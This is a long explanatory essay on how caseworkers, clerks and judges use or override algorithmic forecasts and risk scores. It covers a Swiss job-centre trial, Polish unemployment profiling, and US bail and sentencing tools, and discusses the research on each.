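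The chance that people switched after AI advice also varied with their experience of AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined people's knowledge of, familiarity with and use of AI into one index. The estimated chance of switching was 20% at the bottom of the index, rose to 25% for people with a little background, and fell to 16% at the top. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as overconfidence among people who know just enough to be impressed. But very few people were near the top, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

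### Surveys and working conditions

Officials who override an algorithm may have to explain the decision to a supervisor or live with the result, while survey participants face no consequences. This could make officials favour either human or AI advice more than participants do. Research on consumers suggests they would favour human advice. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis in which people who only judged advice rated AI and human advice about equally, while people who had to decide whether to take it preferred human advice. That preference was weaker when the decision felt remote from their own lives. A decision about a made-up teacher in an online questionnaire is very remote, so the experiments may miss a preference for human advisers that officials would show at work. However, officials decide about other people's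 lives, which provides some distance even in real cases.

Repeated use probably makes people more likely to follow a machine's advice. The students in Skitka's flight simulator followed most of their aid's wrong instructions after seeing it be right dozens of times. The Dutch participants saw a single set of scores and never learned whether it was any good. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this as one reason they found no automation bias when studies of aviation and medicine had. They expect deference to grow as officials get used to systems that work, and a one-off survey is poorly suited to detecting a habit that takes months to form. Kahn and colleagues cite a supporting review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

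The order of events also matters. Kahn and colleagues had participants commit to an answer before any advice arrived, and reminded them of it before they could switch. This makes it possible to measure how far advice moves people, but it probably also encourages them to keep their first answer. An official who opens a file and finds the score at the top may never form a first answer. The aircraft task also could not test what happens when an AI fails to raise an alarm, because participants always had to look at the aircraft themselves before receiving any advice.

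Military accidents have happened both when people rejected an automated system's output and when they relied on it. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. In 2003 the American Patriot missile's automated identification system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame a chain of human and machine failures, including an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

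No survey of individuals would have picked up that practice. The Patriot crews' organisation had largely decided how much weight to give the machine before any aircraft appeared on the screen. Kahn and colleagues accept that their results would not apply to such a case. If standing procedures require soldiers to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, soldiers who judge its accuracy well but follow the procedures will make the same mistakes as credulous ones.

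## Swiss job centres: a prediction offered as a second opinion

In a trial in Fribourg in 2013 and 2014, caseworkers, who answer to supervisors, saw a forecast of how long a client would be out of work. Arni and Körtner analysed the results more than a decade later. The forecast came from a type of statistical model that economists already used widely.

In employment services, profiling means estimating early on who is likely to stay unemployed for long, so that staff can give those people more help. Swiss caseworkers decide how often to meet a job seeker, how many applications to demand each month, whom to send on a course and when to cut benefits as a sanction. They also tend to be optimistic. *Die Rolle von Erwartungshaltungen in der Stellensuche und der RAV-Beratung* (Arni and Schiprowski, 2015), the official report on the trial, cites earlier research in which caseworkers underestimated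 their clients' time out of work by about 100 days on average. The forecast was meant to correct this optimism.

### How the trial worked

At the first full meeting, two or three weeks after a job seeker registered, the caseworker filled in a form with the ratings the algorithm used, along with the person's wage expectations and applications. The caseworker also wrote down their own estimate of how many days the person would need to find work. The software calculated its forecast only after this.

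Caseworkers saw the forecast in a randomly chosen half of cases. A new screen showed it in days, along with a "barometer" of the risk of long unemployment, from low to high. According to the trial's registry entry, *Algorithmic Profiling and the Beliefs of Caseworkers and Jobseekers* (2026), the same screen repeated the caseworker's own estimate, so any disagreement was immediately obvious.

Arni and Körtner's sample has 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. Forecasts were displayed for 1,572 of the job seekers and withheld for the other 1,611. Every caseworker had clients in both groups, so differences in caseworkers' strictness or diligence don't distort the comparison. But a caseworker's time is limited, so an extra meeting with a client in one group may mean one fewer with a client in the other, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups.

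The caseworkers found the tool's form slow and repetitive, and most refused to complete it until their supervisors made it almost compulsory. Arni and Körtner therefore start their sample in October 2013, after a round of training had raised participation to about 90%.

### A poor forecast that usually pointed the right way

The forecasts explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were actually unemployed, and the caseworkers' own estimates explained only 3.3%. When two job seekers had forecasts 100 days apart, their actual times out of work differed by only 4 days on average, compared with 33 days when a caseworker's estimates for two people were 100 days apart.

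Yet about 60% of the forecasts gave what Arni and Schiprowski call a right signal. A signal is right if the forecast and the time the job seeker actually takes to find work are both longer, or both shorter, than the caseworker's estimate. For example, if the caseworker expects 90 days, the forecast is 150 and the person finds work after 400, the signal is right even though the forecast is out by 250 days.

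A forecast can do fairly well on this measure while containing no information about the individual. One reason is that caseworkers were too optimistic by 82 days on average and the forecasts by only 65, so the forecasts leaned in the right direction for people in general. The other reason is chance. If the estimate, the forecast and the actual duration were three numbers drawn at random from the same hat, the estimate would be the middle number a third of the time. The other two-thirds of the time it would be the lowest or the highest, and the forecast and the actual duration would both lie on the same side of it. Chance alone would therefore give 67% right signals, not 50%.

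In Fribourg the actual durations were longer and more spread out than the estimates, which lowers that figure. A rough calculation from the published averages, spreads and slopes suggests that a forecast with no information about the individual would have scored just under 60%. Arni and Körtner take the 60% as a sign that the algorithm added something to what caseworkers knew. It probably added little more than a mild correction to their optimism, and a general reminder that most people take longer than caseworkers expect could have done the same.

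The forecasts were poor largely because the designers were in a hurry. They estimated the model in early 2013, when they had followed the job seekers in their data for at most 141 days and about 90% of those people were still looking for work. The designers filled in the missing unemployment durations from similar people in older records. Those records lacked the caseworkers' ratings, so the model could capture little of how motivation or self-confidence relates to long unemployment. The designers also checked the model against the filled-in durations, and on that test 69 to 90% of its signals were right, depending on the group of job seekers.

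Caseworkers could not have known how weak the forecasts were. They rated 66% of them as realistic, although they disliked the tool as a whole. An algorithm trained on complete data, or a combination of sources, might have deserved more attention. In a comparison by the economist Gerard van den Berg and colleagues, job seekers and caseworkers sometimes knew things about a person's prospects that a machine-learning model did not capture.

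### What caseworkers did with the forecasts

Two to three months after the first meeting, caseworkers estimated the duration again. Both estimates exist for only 1,174 people, 37% of the sample. Caseworkers in both groups revised their estimates, as one would expect after getting to know a client. The estimates of those who had seen a forecast ended up about 8 days lower on average, but this difference could be due to chance.

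That small shift made the estimates more optimistic, although the tool was meant to curb optimism. Forecasts of 90 days or less lowered the second estimate by about 24 days, while forecasts of more than 180 days raised it by about 3. This looks like selective adherence, with optimistic caseworkers accepting good news and ignoring bad, but the figures are too imprecise to establish it. The data presumably also exclude people who had found a job by the second meeting. And because caseworkers received months of other news between the two estimates, the change can't provide a proper measure of the weight of advice. Still, caseworkers didn't change their estimates much, which was right given how weak the forecast was.

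Their behaviour changed more clearly. The table shows the effect of displaying the forecast, in percentage points, for job seekers with short, medium and long forecasts. The figures are sums of the coefficients that Arni and Körtner report.

| Outcome | Forecast of 90 days or less | 91 to 180 days | More than 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second meeting within 30 days | +5.9 | −1.1 | −1.5 |
| Place on a programme within 90 days | +0.3 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
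| Sanction within 90 days | +0.2 | +2.3 | −1.5 |
| Left for a job within 3 months | +6.6 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| Left for a job within 12 months | +5.0 | +2.7 | −0.8 |

Caseworkers who saw a forecast of short unemployment were more likely to call the person back for a meeting within a month. This went against official guidelines, which recommended a meeting every two months for people with good prospects and one or two a month for most others. Caseworkers did nothing extra for people with long forecasts, the group the policy was meant to help. The people with short forecasts found work sooner, but by 12 months their advantage over people with middling forecasts was small enough to be due to chance.

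The caseworkers gave extra time to people with good forecasts, who were otherwise much like everybody else. The forecasts were poor. Among job seekers whose forecasts stayed hidden, those expected to be unemployed for a short time left for a job within three months at almost exactly the same rate as those expected to take a middling time. Arni and Körtner describe the caseworkers' effort as shifting to people who already had good prospects, which isn't quite right given how little the forecasts distinguished these two groups.

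The gain in jobs is surprisingly large. For every 100 people with a short forecast, about six more had an early second meeting and between six and seven more had a job within three months. The extra meetings can hardly have led to jobs for nearly everyone who attended them, so either the true effect is smaller or something else also changed. Perhaps caseworkers passed on their optimism. Job seekers did not send more applications, but those with short forecasts seem to have lowered the minimum wage they would accept by roughly 360 francs a month relative to similar people whose forecasts stayed hidden, though this estimate is also imprecise. Their earnings over the following two years were no lower, and they were no more likely to become unemployed again.

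So the trial failed on the policy's terms, but some job seekers probably benefited. The policy assumed that help does the most good for people who face the longest unemployment, which may not be true. Writing about a similar tool in Sweden, Rambjer (2025) argues in *Prediction versus Discretion* that even a perfect forecast of risk may send help to the wrong people, because those most at risk are not always those who gain most from a programme.

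### The forecast as a benchmark

Arni and Körtner's explanation for why caseworkers respond to a short forecast by working harder is that their supervisors follow the results. The Swiss authorities rate job centres on an index, half of which depends on how quickly people come off benefits. Most supervisors check the index at least monthly. Few caseworkers have written targets (23% in a 2013 survey), but another 57% discuss the results informally with their supervisor.

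Without a forecast, a supervisor can't easily tell whether someone who has been unemployed for five months is a hard case or a badly handled one. Five months looks like the caseworker's fault if the forecast was 60 days, but like good work if it was 250. A caseworker who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to put extra effort into people with short forecasts and can relax about the rest.

The simpler of the paper's two models puts this into a formula. Let p be the forecast, and let b be the time the caseworker expects the person to need without extra effort. Supervisors tolerate a duration of up to κ times the forecast, so κ = 1.2 means they overlook an overrun of 20%. Let e be the share by which the caseworker's effort shortens the expected duration. To stay within the limit, the caseworker needs b(1 − e) to be no more than κp, which requires effort of at least

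e = 1 − κp/b

Suppose b is 120 days and κ is 1.2. If the forecast is 100 days, the limit is 120 and the caseworker doesn't have to do anything special. If the forecast is 80 days, the limit is 96 and the required effort is 0.2. A forecast of 50 days requires an effort of 0.5.

In the second model, luck also affects how long the search takes, so effort changes only the chance of missing the limit. Effort is worth most when the expected duration is close to the limit. More work is wasted if the caseworker expects to meet the limit easily or if meeting it looks hopeless. The response to a short forecast should therefore be strongest where the caseworker also expected the person to find work quickly.

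The effect was strongest when both the forecast and the caseworker's estimate were 90 days or less, which fits the model. In those cases, displaying the forecast raised the chance of an early second meeting by about 13 percentage points. The other combinations fit the model less well. With a short forecast, the effect was zero where the caseworker had expected 91 to 180 days and about 6 points where they had expected longer, although the model implies that the effect should fade as the limit gets further out of reach. When both the forecast and the estimate were in the middle range, displaying the forecast cut early meetings by 7 points, which the model does not obviously explain. Some of these groups are small, so both the good fit and the poor ones are weak evidence about the model.

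Arni and Körtner consider several rival explanations. If caseworkers had simply ignored the software, displaying the forecast would have changed nothing. If they had updated their beliefs and followed the policy, they would have spent more time on people forecast to be unemployed for a long time. The most serious rival is cream-skimming, in which staff focus on easy clients because successes look good or effort seems to achieve more with them. Caseworkers who cream-skim should do so with or without an algorithm. But when the forecast was hidden, caseworkers did not give earlier appointments to people they expected to find work quickly.

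This is a fair test of whether caseworkers habitually cream-skim, but it doesn't rule out that they would like to favour easy clients and don't trust their own judgement about who is easy. A forecast that matched their hunch might give them the confidence to act on it, and the effect would again be largest where the forecast and the hunch agreed.

The main conjecture is that supervisors looked at the forecasts. Arni and Körtner call this a key assumption but offer no data on it. The software also recorded the caseworker's own estimate in every case, so a supervisor who could read the forecasts could perhaps have held caseworkers to those estimates too, including in the group that saw no forecast. A direct test would show some forecasts only to the caseworker and others to both the caseworker and the supervisor.

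The model also explains results that were already known and has not yet predicted a new one. Arni and Schiprowski had reported in 2015 that short forecasts led to more intensive counselling and faster job finding, and the trial was registered in June 2026, after the paper's May draft. The length of the forecast also had a clear effect on only one of the four caseworker behaviours, meetings.

If the explanation is right, a caseworker can disagree with a colleague's opinion and forget about it, but anyone can later use a forecast on file, however accurate, to judge how well the caseworker did. The Fribourg forecast came without a recommended action, so it could expose caseworkers to blame but could not shield them from it as a recommendation might.

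### Poland's three profiles

In 2014, Poland introduced a system for profiling unemployed people that did recommend an action. A clerk interviewed each person at a computer, and the system used 24 pieces of information to place them in one of three profiles. The scoring followed simple fixed rules and did not learn from data. The profile determined which help the person could apply for. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, an account by the researcher Jędrzej Niklas, the system placed about two-thirds of people in the second profile, which received most of the resources. It placed around 30% in the third, for people with serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and job centres offered them little in practice.

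The government first intended the system to advise clerks, who could accept or refuse its choice. Early statistics suggest that they overrode it in just under 1 in 100 cases. They did so rarely mostly because they lacked the time to consider cases in detail, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned the decision.

Agreement with the computer is unlikely to explain such a low override rate in Poland. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that clerks were critical of the algorithm and reluctant to overrule it, but also had ways of working around it without openly correcting it, so the low rate doesn't show that they always gave in. For example, in the interview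 they had to match what a person said about the main obstacle to finding work with one of 22 preset answers, and choosing a different answer could change the score without an override appearing in the statistics.

Practice also varied from office to office. In many places the computer's profile was final, while in others clerks treated it as one part of a wider assessment and sometimes adjusted the outcome to suit the unemployed person. *How Context Matters*, a 2025 study of the same system, attributes these differences not only to people's tendency to over-rely on machines but also to policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology.

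The ministry had reasons to discourage overrides. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) explains that it had no direct authority over local job centres and could influence them mainly through legislation and the software they used. In 2011, fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people got a place on any programme, while about 90% belonged to a group with legal priority, so clerks had been choosing among them largely at their own discretion. The ministry wanted these choices to be more uniform, and an algorithm that clerks could freely ignore would have done little to achieve that.

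Unemployed people had no right to learn how the system had scored them, and Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska write in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that profiling also deprived them of a right of appeal. Their main protection against a wrong profile was therefore the clerk's power to override it, which clerks almost never openly used.

The Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, found the scheme ineffective and potentially discriminatory, since single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third profile. The Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal on a more formal point, arguing that parliament, not the government, should have decided which personal data it could use. In 2018 the Tribunal ruled against the system on that point, not because clerks had rarely disagreed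 with the computer. The government then moved to abolish profiling by December 2019.

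## Risk scores before judges

American judges override risk scores far more often than Polish clerks overrode their profiles. US courts use the scores mainly soon after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to hold someone in jail until trial, and at sentencing. Most of the evidence concerns simple statistical formulas that courts used between the early 2000s and 2019.

### From a criminal record to a recommendation

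At the first hearing after an arrest, the judge usually chooses between releasing the person on a promise to return and setting money bail, a sum the person must post to leave jail. The main risks are that the person may miss a court date or commit a new crime before the trial. States differ on how much each risk should count. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives New York as an example of a state whose law focuses only on the risk of a missed court date.

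*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) describes how two of the scores work. One, the Public Safety Assessment, is used in more than 40 counties. Its designers ran a regression on 750,000 past cases to find which facts were associated with missed court dates and new arrests, then turned the results into whole-number points. The points depend on the person's age and criminal history, mainly earlier convictions and missed court dates, but not on race or gender. The judge sees a score from 1 to 6 for the risk of a missed court date, another for the risk of a new arrest, and a yes-or-no warning about violent crime.

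The score Kentucky used from 2011 came from a checklist. Court staff answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether the person had another case pending or a verified local address, and added up the points, up to 24. They told the judge only whether the total was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). A judge who heard "moderate" knew that the person was riskier than someone rated "low", but not how likely either was to cause trouble.

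So far, the software has only predicted how likely something is. Turning that prediction into a recommendation about what to do requires someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a fixed formula combines the three scores with considerations such as the county's resources and its tolerance for misconduct to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature. Kentucky's legislature made the choice in a 2011 law, which recommended release without money bail, which Albright calls lenient bail, for everyone at low or moderate risk.

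Under the legislature's limit of 14 points, about 90% of cases fell into the low and moderate groups, but judges had been granting lenient bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend lenient bail only below 4 points. Either limit could be used with the same scores, which can rank defendants by risk but don't determine how many of them a court should jail.

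The number of people who also advise the judge varies by court. In Dane County, the judge reads a police officer's sworn account of the arrest. The prosecutor sometimes adds to it, and the defence lawyer sometimes describes the person's job, family and time in the area. In Kentucky, a court employee interviews the defendant, works out the score and presents the case to a judge by phone within a day. The judge decides in a few minutes. A judge who wants to weigh the score against a human opinion therefore hears both from the same person. In New York City, the Criminal Justice Agency also handles both the interview and the score. It supplied the data for Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025).

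### The 2011 reform in Kentucky

The Kentucky law took effect in June 2011. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, and over the phone "flight risk" was enough. Megan Stevenson, a law professor, studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). In a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018), Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac calculated that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, compared with the actual rise of 4 points.

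The share of people released without having to post bail rose more, by 13 percentage points in the first months, according to The Intercept's (2020) report on Stevenson's study. Some of these people would presumably have paid their bail and gone home anyway, which may partly explain why total releases rose so little. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the initial gain had disappeared. Stevenson concluded that judges had returned to their earlier habits.

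The Intercept also describes a 2019 study in which Kentucky judges overrode the recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for white defendants with similar scores. This could be selective adherence, but judges also hear about the alleged offence, and some places are stricter than others. Before the reform, rural defendants were about 8 points more likely to be detained than defendants in cities and suburbs, according to a passage from Stevenson in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026). The racial gap could therefore come from judges treating Black and white defendants differently, or partly from Black and white defendants appearing before different judges. In either case, Black defendants benefited less from the same recommendation.

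### Cover against blame

A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may have to answer for it in public. A judge who jails someone harmless seldom does, because nobody can show what that person would have done. Albright builds a model on this asymmetry. Let m be the chance that a person on lenient bail misses court or commits a new crime, and B the blame the judge expects in that event. Let d be the chance that money bail keeps the person in jail, and J the cost the judge attaches to jailing someone. The judge sets money bail when

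m·B > d·J

Suppose m is 0.3, B is 10, d is 0.5 and J is 4. The judge's expected loss is 3 from lenient bail and 2 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the law recommends lenient bail, the judge can point out that the release followed the legislature's policy. That might reduce B to 6 and the expected loss from lenient bail to 1.8. The judge now releases the person, although the chance of misconduct is still 0.3.

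Kentucky offered an unusual chance to test this idea, because judges could get the risk levels both before and after the law, and staff calculated them the same way throughout. A judge who knows a defendant's risk level learns nothing more about the defendant from a recommendation that follows automatically from that level. If recommendations affected judges only by informing them, the law should not have changed their decisions. Albright analysed about 131,000 bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013. After the law, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 15 percentage points from a base of 31%, relative to high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing.

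But the law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some may have started using them only when it took effect. Albright uses the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't, to estimate how many. Crossing that boundary changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it, which suggests that judges were already using the levels in about 80% of cases. At the boundary between moderate and high risk, where the new recommendation stopped, the gap grew from 6.5 to 12.7 points. After allowing for judges who had only just begun to use the levels, Albright attributes between 4.6 and 6.2 points to the recommendation. Defendants just inside the high-risk level got lenient bail 16% of the time, so those points amount to an increase of 30 to 40%.

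The range is less certain than it looks because it is calculated as if each estimate were exact, and the figures from before the law come from less than three months of data. A simpler and more convincing check is to look at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no criminal record and no other risk factor. Judges hardly need a score to see that these people are low risk, yet their rate of lenient bail still rose by about 15 percentage points from 66%, with a margin of error of about 5 points.

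So the recommendation changed decisions without giving judges much new information about defendants. Whether it did so by protecting them from blame is less certain, because Albright infers this from the pattern and does not measure it. Judges may have felt bound to respect the legislature's policy whether or not anyone would have blamed them. They also now had to give a reason for setting money bail, which took more effort than giving none, even if the reason was only two words. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) proposes a more general model, consistent with any of these explanations, in which a recommendation can change what decision-makers prefer as well as what they believe.

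Albright cites two studies with similar results. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) examined calculation mistakes in American sentencing guidelines and found that mistakenly high or low recommendations still affected sentences. Hausman (2024) found that release rates at US Immigration and Customs Enforcement fell by 50% after the agency stopped recommending release, although it changed its predictions at the same time.

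The best evidence that blame matters comes from elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. They returned to normal soon afterwards, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A judge who ignores a recommendation to detain is easier to blame if the defendant offends again. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for removal over low bail for a man who went on to kill, partly because the bail was inconsistent with the risk assessment. But judges would also follow more recommendations to detain if they simply became harsher before an election with anyone who looked dangerous.

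These cases suggest why a recommendation carries more institutional force than a prediction. A judge given only a prediction, as in Fribourg, has to choose how much risk to accept and answer for that choice alone. With a recommendation, somebody else has already chosen, so the judge can share the blame by following it but has a visible departure to explain otherwise.

A recommendation's influence depends on how hard or risky it is for an official to depart from it. Even after the Kentucky law, judges set money bail for roughly half of the people for whom it recommended release. They could do so with a couple of words to a court employee, whereas the Polish clerks feared trouble with their supervisors if they departed from a recommendation.

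The blame explanation does not easily account for the later decline in Kentucky, since the protection should have lasted as long as the law did. Judges may have found that the protection was weaker than they had hoped. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal court judges, points to a possible reason: a score that misrepresents a risk can damage the legitimacy of the official who uses it. Kentucky also stopped using this version of its score in June 2013, so the change of tool may partly explain the decline.

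### Sentencing scores in Virginia

Virginia introduced risk scores for felony sentencing in the early 2000s. Unlike a bail decision, sentencing requires the judge to punish someone as well as guard against future crime. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores led judges to give longer sentences to defendants with higher scores and shorter ones to those with lower scores, but found no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

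Part of the reason was how judges treated young defendants. Young people tend to get high risk scores because they reoffend more often, but many judges also consider them less to blame. For this reason, Stevenson and the law professor Christopher Slobogin called youth a "double-edged sword" in the title of a 2018 article. Virginia judges often gave young defendants lenient sentences despite their high scores. This leniency would be a mistake if the only purpose of a sentence were to reduce crime, but a judge who also wants the punishment to fit the person's responsibility may have good reason for it.

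In their 2019 draft, Stevenson and Doleac attributed at least part of the failure to reduce reoffending to judges' discretion. Their published 2024 version makes the score look less helpful. They simulated judges following the recommendations strictly and found that fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants would have received longer sentences relative to others. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how much weight one gives to imprisonment, reoffending and leniency to the young, which no measure of predictive accuracy can determine.

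Stevenson and Doleac could detect no gain in public safety and no reduction in imprisonment when judges used their discretion. Judges also used the scores less over time, as they did in Kentucky. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expected deference to grow as officials got used to systems that work, but judges rarely see whether a score works. Someone in prison can't reoffend in the community, and someone who stays out of trouble after release is unlikely to come back to court.

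### The randomised trial in Dane County

The Kentucky and Virginia studies compare decisions before and after a reform, so anything else that changed at the same time could affect the results. Imai and colleagues ran what they describe as the first real-world randomised trial of a risk score's effect on judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The state's supreme court had held in *State v. Loomis* (2016) that a sentencing judge may consider a risk score but must not let it determine the sentence.

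Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for every case. The judge received a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the person's age and record only if the case number was even. Clerks gave out the numbers in order of arrival, and prosecutors could not choose them. The judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

The published analyses use interim data on the first hearings of 1,891 people. The table, calculated from the published counts, compares the two groups. A signature bond releases a person on a signed promise to return, and cash bail requires a deposit.

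| | Judge didn't see the score (943 cases) | Judge saw the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Cash bail where the recommendation was cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the recommendation was a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the score raised judges' agreement with the recommendation by 5.6 percentage points, from about 70%, with a standard error of 2.0. The score affected which defendants got cash bail but had almost no effect on how often judges set it, though the sample is too small to rule out a change of about 4 points in either direction. When the recommendation was cash bail, judges who saw it set cash bail about 8 points more often,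 with a margin of error of 7 or 8 points. When the recommendation was a signature bond, they set cash bail slightly less often, which could be due to chance. These two shifts nearly cancel out in the total.

Judges therefore gave the score some weight, but not a lot. Kentucky's recommendation seems to have had a larger effect, perhaps because a statute backed it and judges had to give a reason for departing from it, whereas the Dane County recommendation was a printout that the judge could ignore. The courts, defendants and judges differ in other ways too. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County records to simulate judges who respond differently to the score, and examines how these differences could bias the estimated effect.

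Imai and colleagues also found what they call suggestive evidence that the score affected men and women differently. When the judge saw the score, signature bonds rose from 79% to 84% among women and fell from 74% to 72% among men. With only 400 women in the sample, the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences.

It is harder to tell whether the score improved decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who would not have. But nobody can observe how a person who got cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond, so nobody can count the people who got cash bail unnecessarily.

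Randomisation offers a way round this. Take missed court dates, and let s be the share of people who would turn up if they got a signature bond. Because case numbers decided who was in which group, s should be about the same in both. Within each group,

unnecessary cash bail = s − (signature bond and turned up)

Nobody knows s, the share of people who would turn up if given a signature bond, but it cancels out when one group's error rate is subtracted from the other's. Without the score, 23.1% of people got a signature bond and missed court, and 51.6% got one and turned up. With the score, the figures were 23.3% and 51.1%. The combined rate of both kinds of error was less than 1 percentage point higher when the judge saw the score, with a margin of error of about 7 points. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in their fuller analysis. The trial rules out a large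 benefit, but not a modest one.

They also estimated how the recommendations would have performed with no judge involved. No cases in the trial were decided that way, so they could only calculate upper and lower bounds. For missed court dates and violent crime, the bounds still showed that following every recommendation would have produced more errors than the judges made. The main problem was unnecessary cash bail. The formula recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while judges set it in about 25%.

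This is mostly evidence against the recommendation, and less against the prediction. A county could keep the same scores and recommend cash bail only at higher ones, which would mean fewer unnecessary demands for cash but more missed court dates and crimes. The comparison also treats the two kinds of error as equally bad. Imai and colleagues conclude that the recommendations may be too severe unless a county gives enough weight to preventing new crimes and missed court dates, as some counties might. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that replacing the judge with a language model made decisions worse, but the model dates from 2024 or earlier, so the result is a poor guide to how current models would perform.

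### Which overrides help

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues made a strong case for prediction over judges in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They estimated that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could reduce the jail population by 42% with no change in crime. They too could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they compared judges. If courts assign cases more or less at random, strict and lenient judges face similar defendants. The extra people whom lenient judges release then show how some of those whom strict judges jail would have behaved. This method provides no direct evidence about people whom every judge would jail.

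The 42% figure also applies to a system in which the algorithm decides alone. Albright points out that people usually make the final decision, so it is more useful to know how well judges do when they override the algorithm. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied this in an American city using data from October 2016 onward. They found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most judges' overrides were no better than overriding recommendations at random.

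The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm, so discretion had some value. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports a sample of 62 judges, so this group was about six people. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, although such an address predicts misconduct poorly. The better judges may have been better at choosing which extra facts to use, but six people are too few to show how to override well. A court that wanted to let only its better judges override would also need years of data to identify them, and would have to tell the others that they could not.

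The main reply is that these studies grade judges on an aim the judges may not share. An algorithm that predicts any new arrest treats an arrest for shoplifting the same as one for a violent crime, while a judge may accept more risk of theft to avoid a small risk of violence. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* similarly argues that choosing which outcome to predict is a moral choice. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) adds that judges may have morally relevant information missing from the data, and that people may regard an individual human decision as more legitimate than a rule.

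This reply works better for some overrides than others. Leniency to young defendants in Virginia makes sense as a deliberate aim. But jailing people with out-of-state addresses seems to serve no aim except preventing them from missing court, and an address is a poor guide to who will do that. An override can therefore be a mistake about the facts or a disagreement about what matters, and courts can tell which only if judges give fuller reasons than "flight risk".

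Some overrides probably also count the same fact twice. RAND's *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* found that judges often depart from recommendations because they penalise criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more than the risk assessment does. Criminal history is usually the main factor in a score, so a judge who raises the predicted risk because of a long record will overestimate it. Radiologists made a similar mistake when they treated an AI's prediction as independent of their own reading. A judge who knows something the score leaves out has better reason to override it, as in Meehl's example of Professor Glotz's broken leg. But a judge may also treat a serious charge more strictly because a repeat offence would do more harm, which is again a matter of aims.

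Judges differ widely in how often they follow the scores. RAND found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation helped predict how often they did so. Two defendants with the same score can get different outcomes depending on which judge hears the case. Scores were supposed to reduce this variation, but it can persist when judges give them very different weight.

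Judges also ignore advice that doesn't come from algorithms. *Judging Risk* (Garrett and Monahan, 2020) describes a federal case about bail in Harris County, Texas, where the court found that judges had departed as much as 66% of the time from the pretrial services department's recommendations to release defendants.

Better evidence is scarce. *Man and machine* describes a review in which more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and an experiment by Green and Chen (2019) in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm. Newer field experiments try to address particular weaknesses. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) studies selective college admissions, where nobody can say for certain which decision was right. Reviewers see one of two equally defensible algorithmic assessments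 of the same application, and the study measures how much their decisions depend on which one they see. Researchers could do the same with judges, whose aims are also in dispute.

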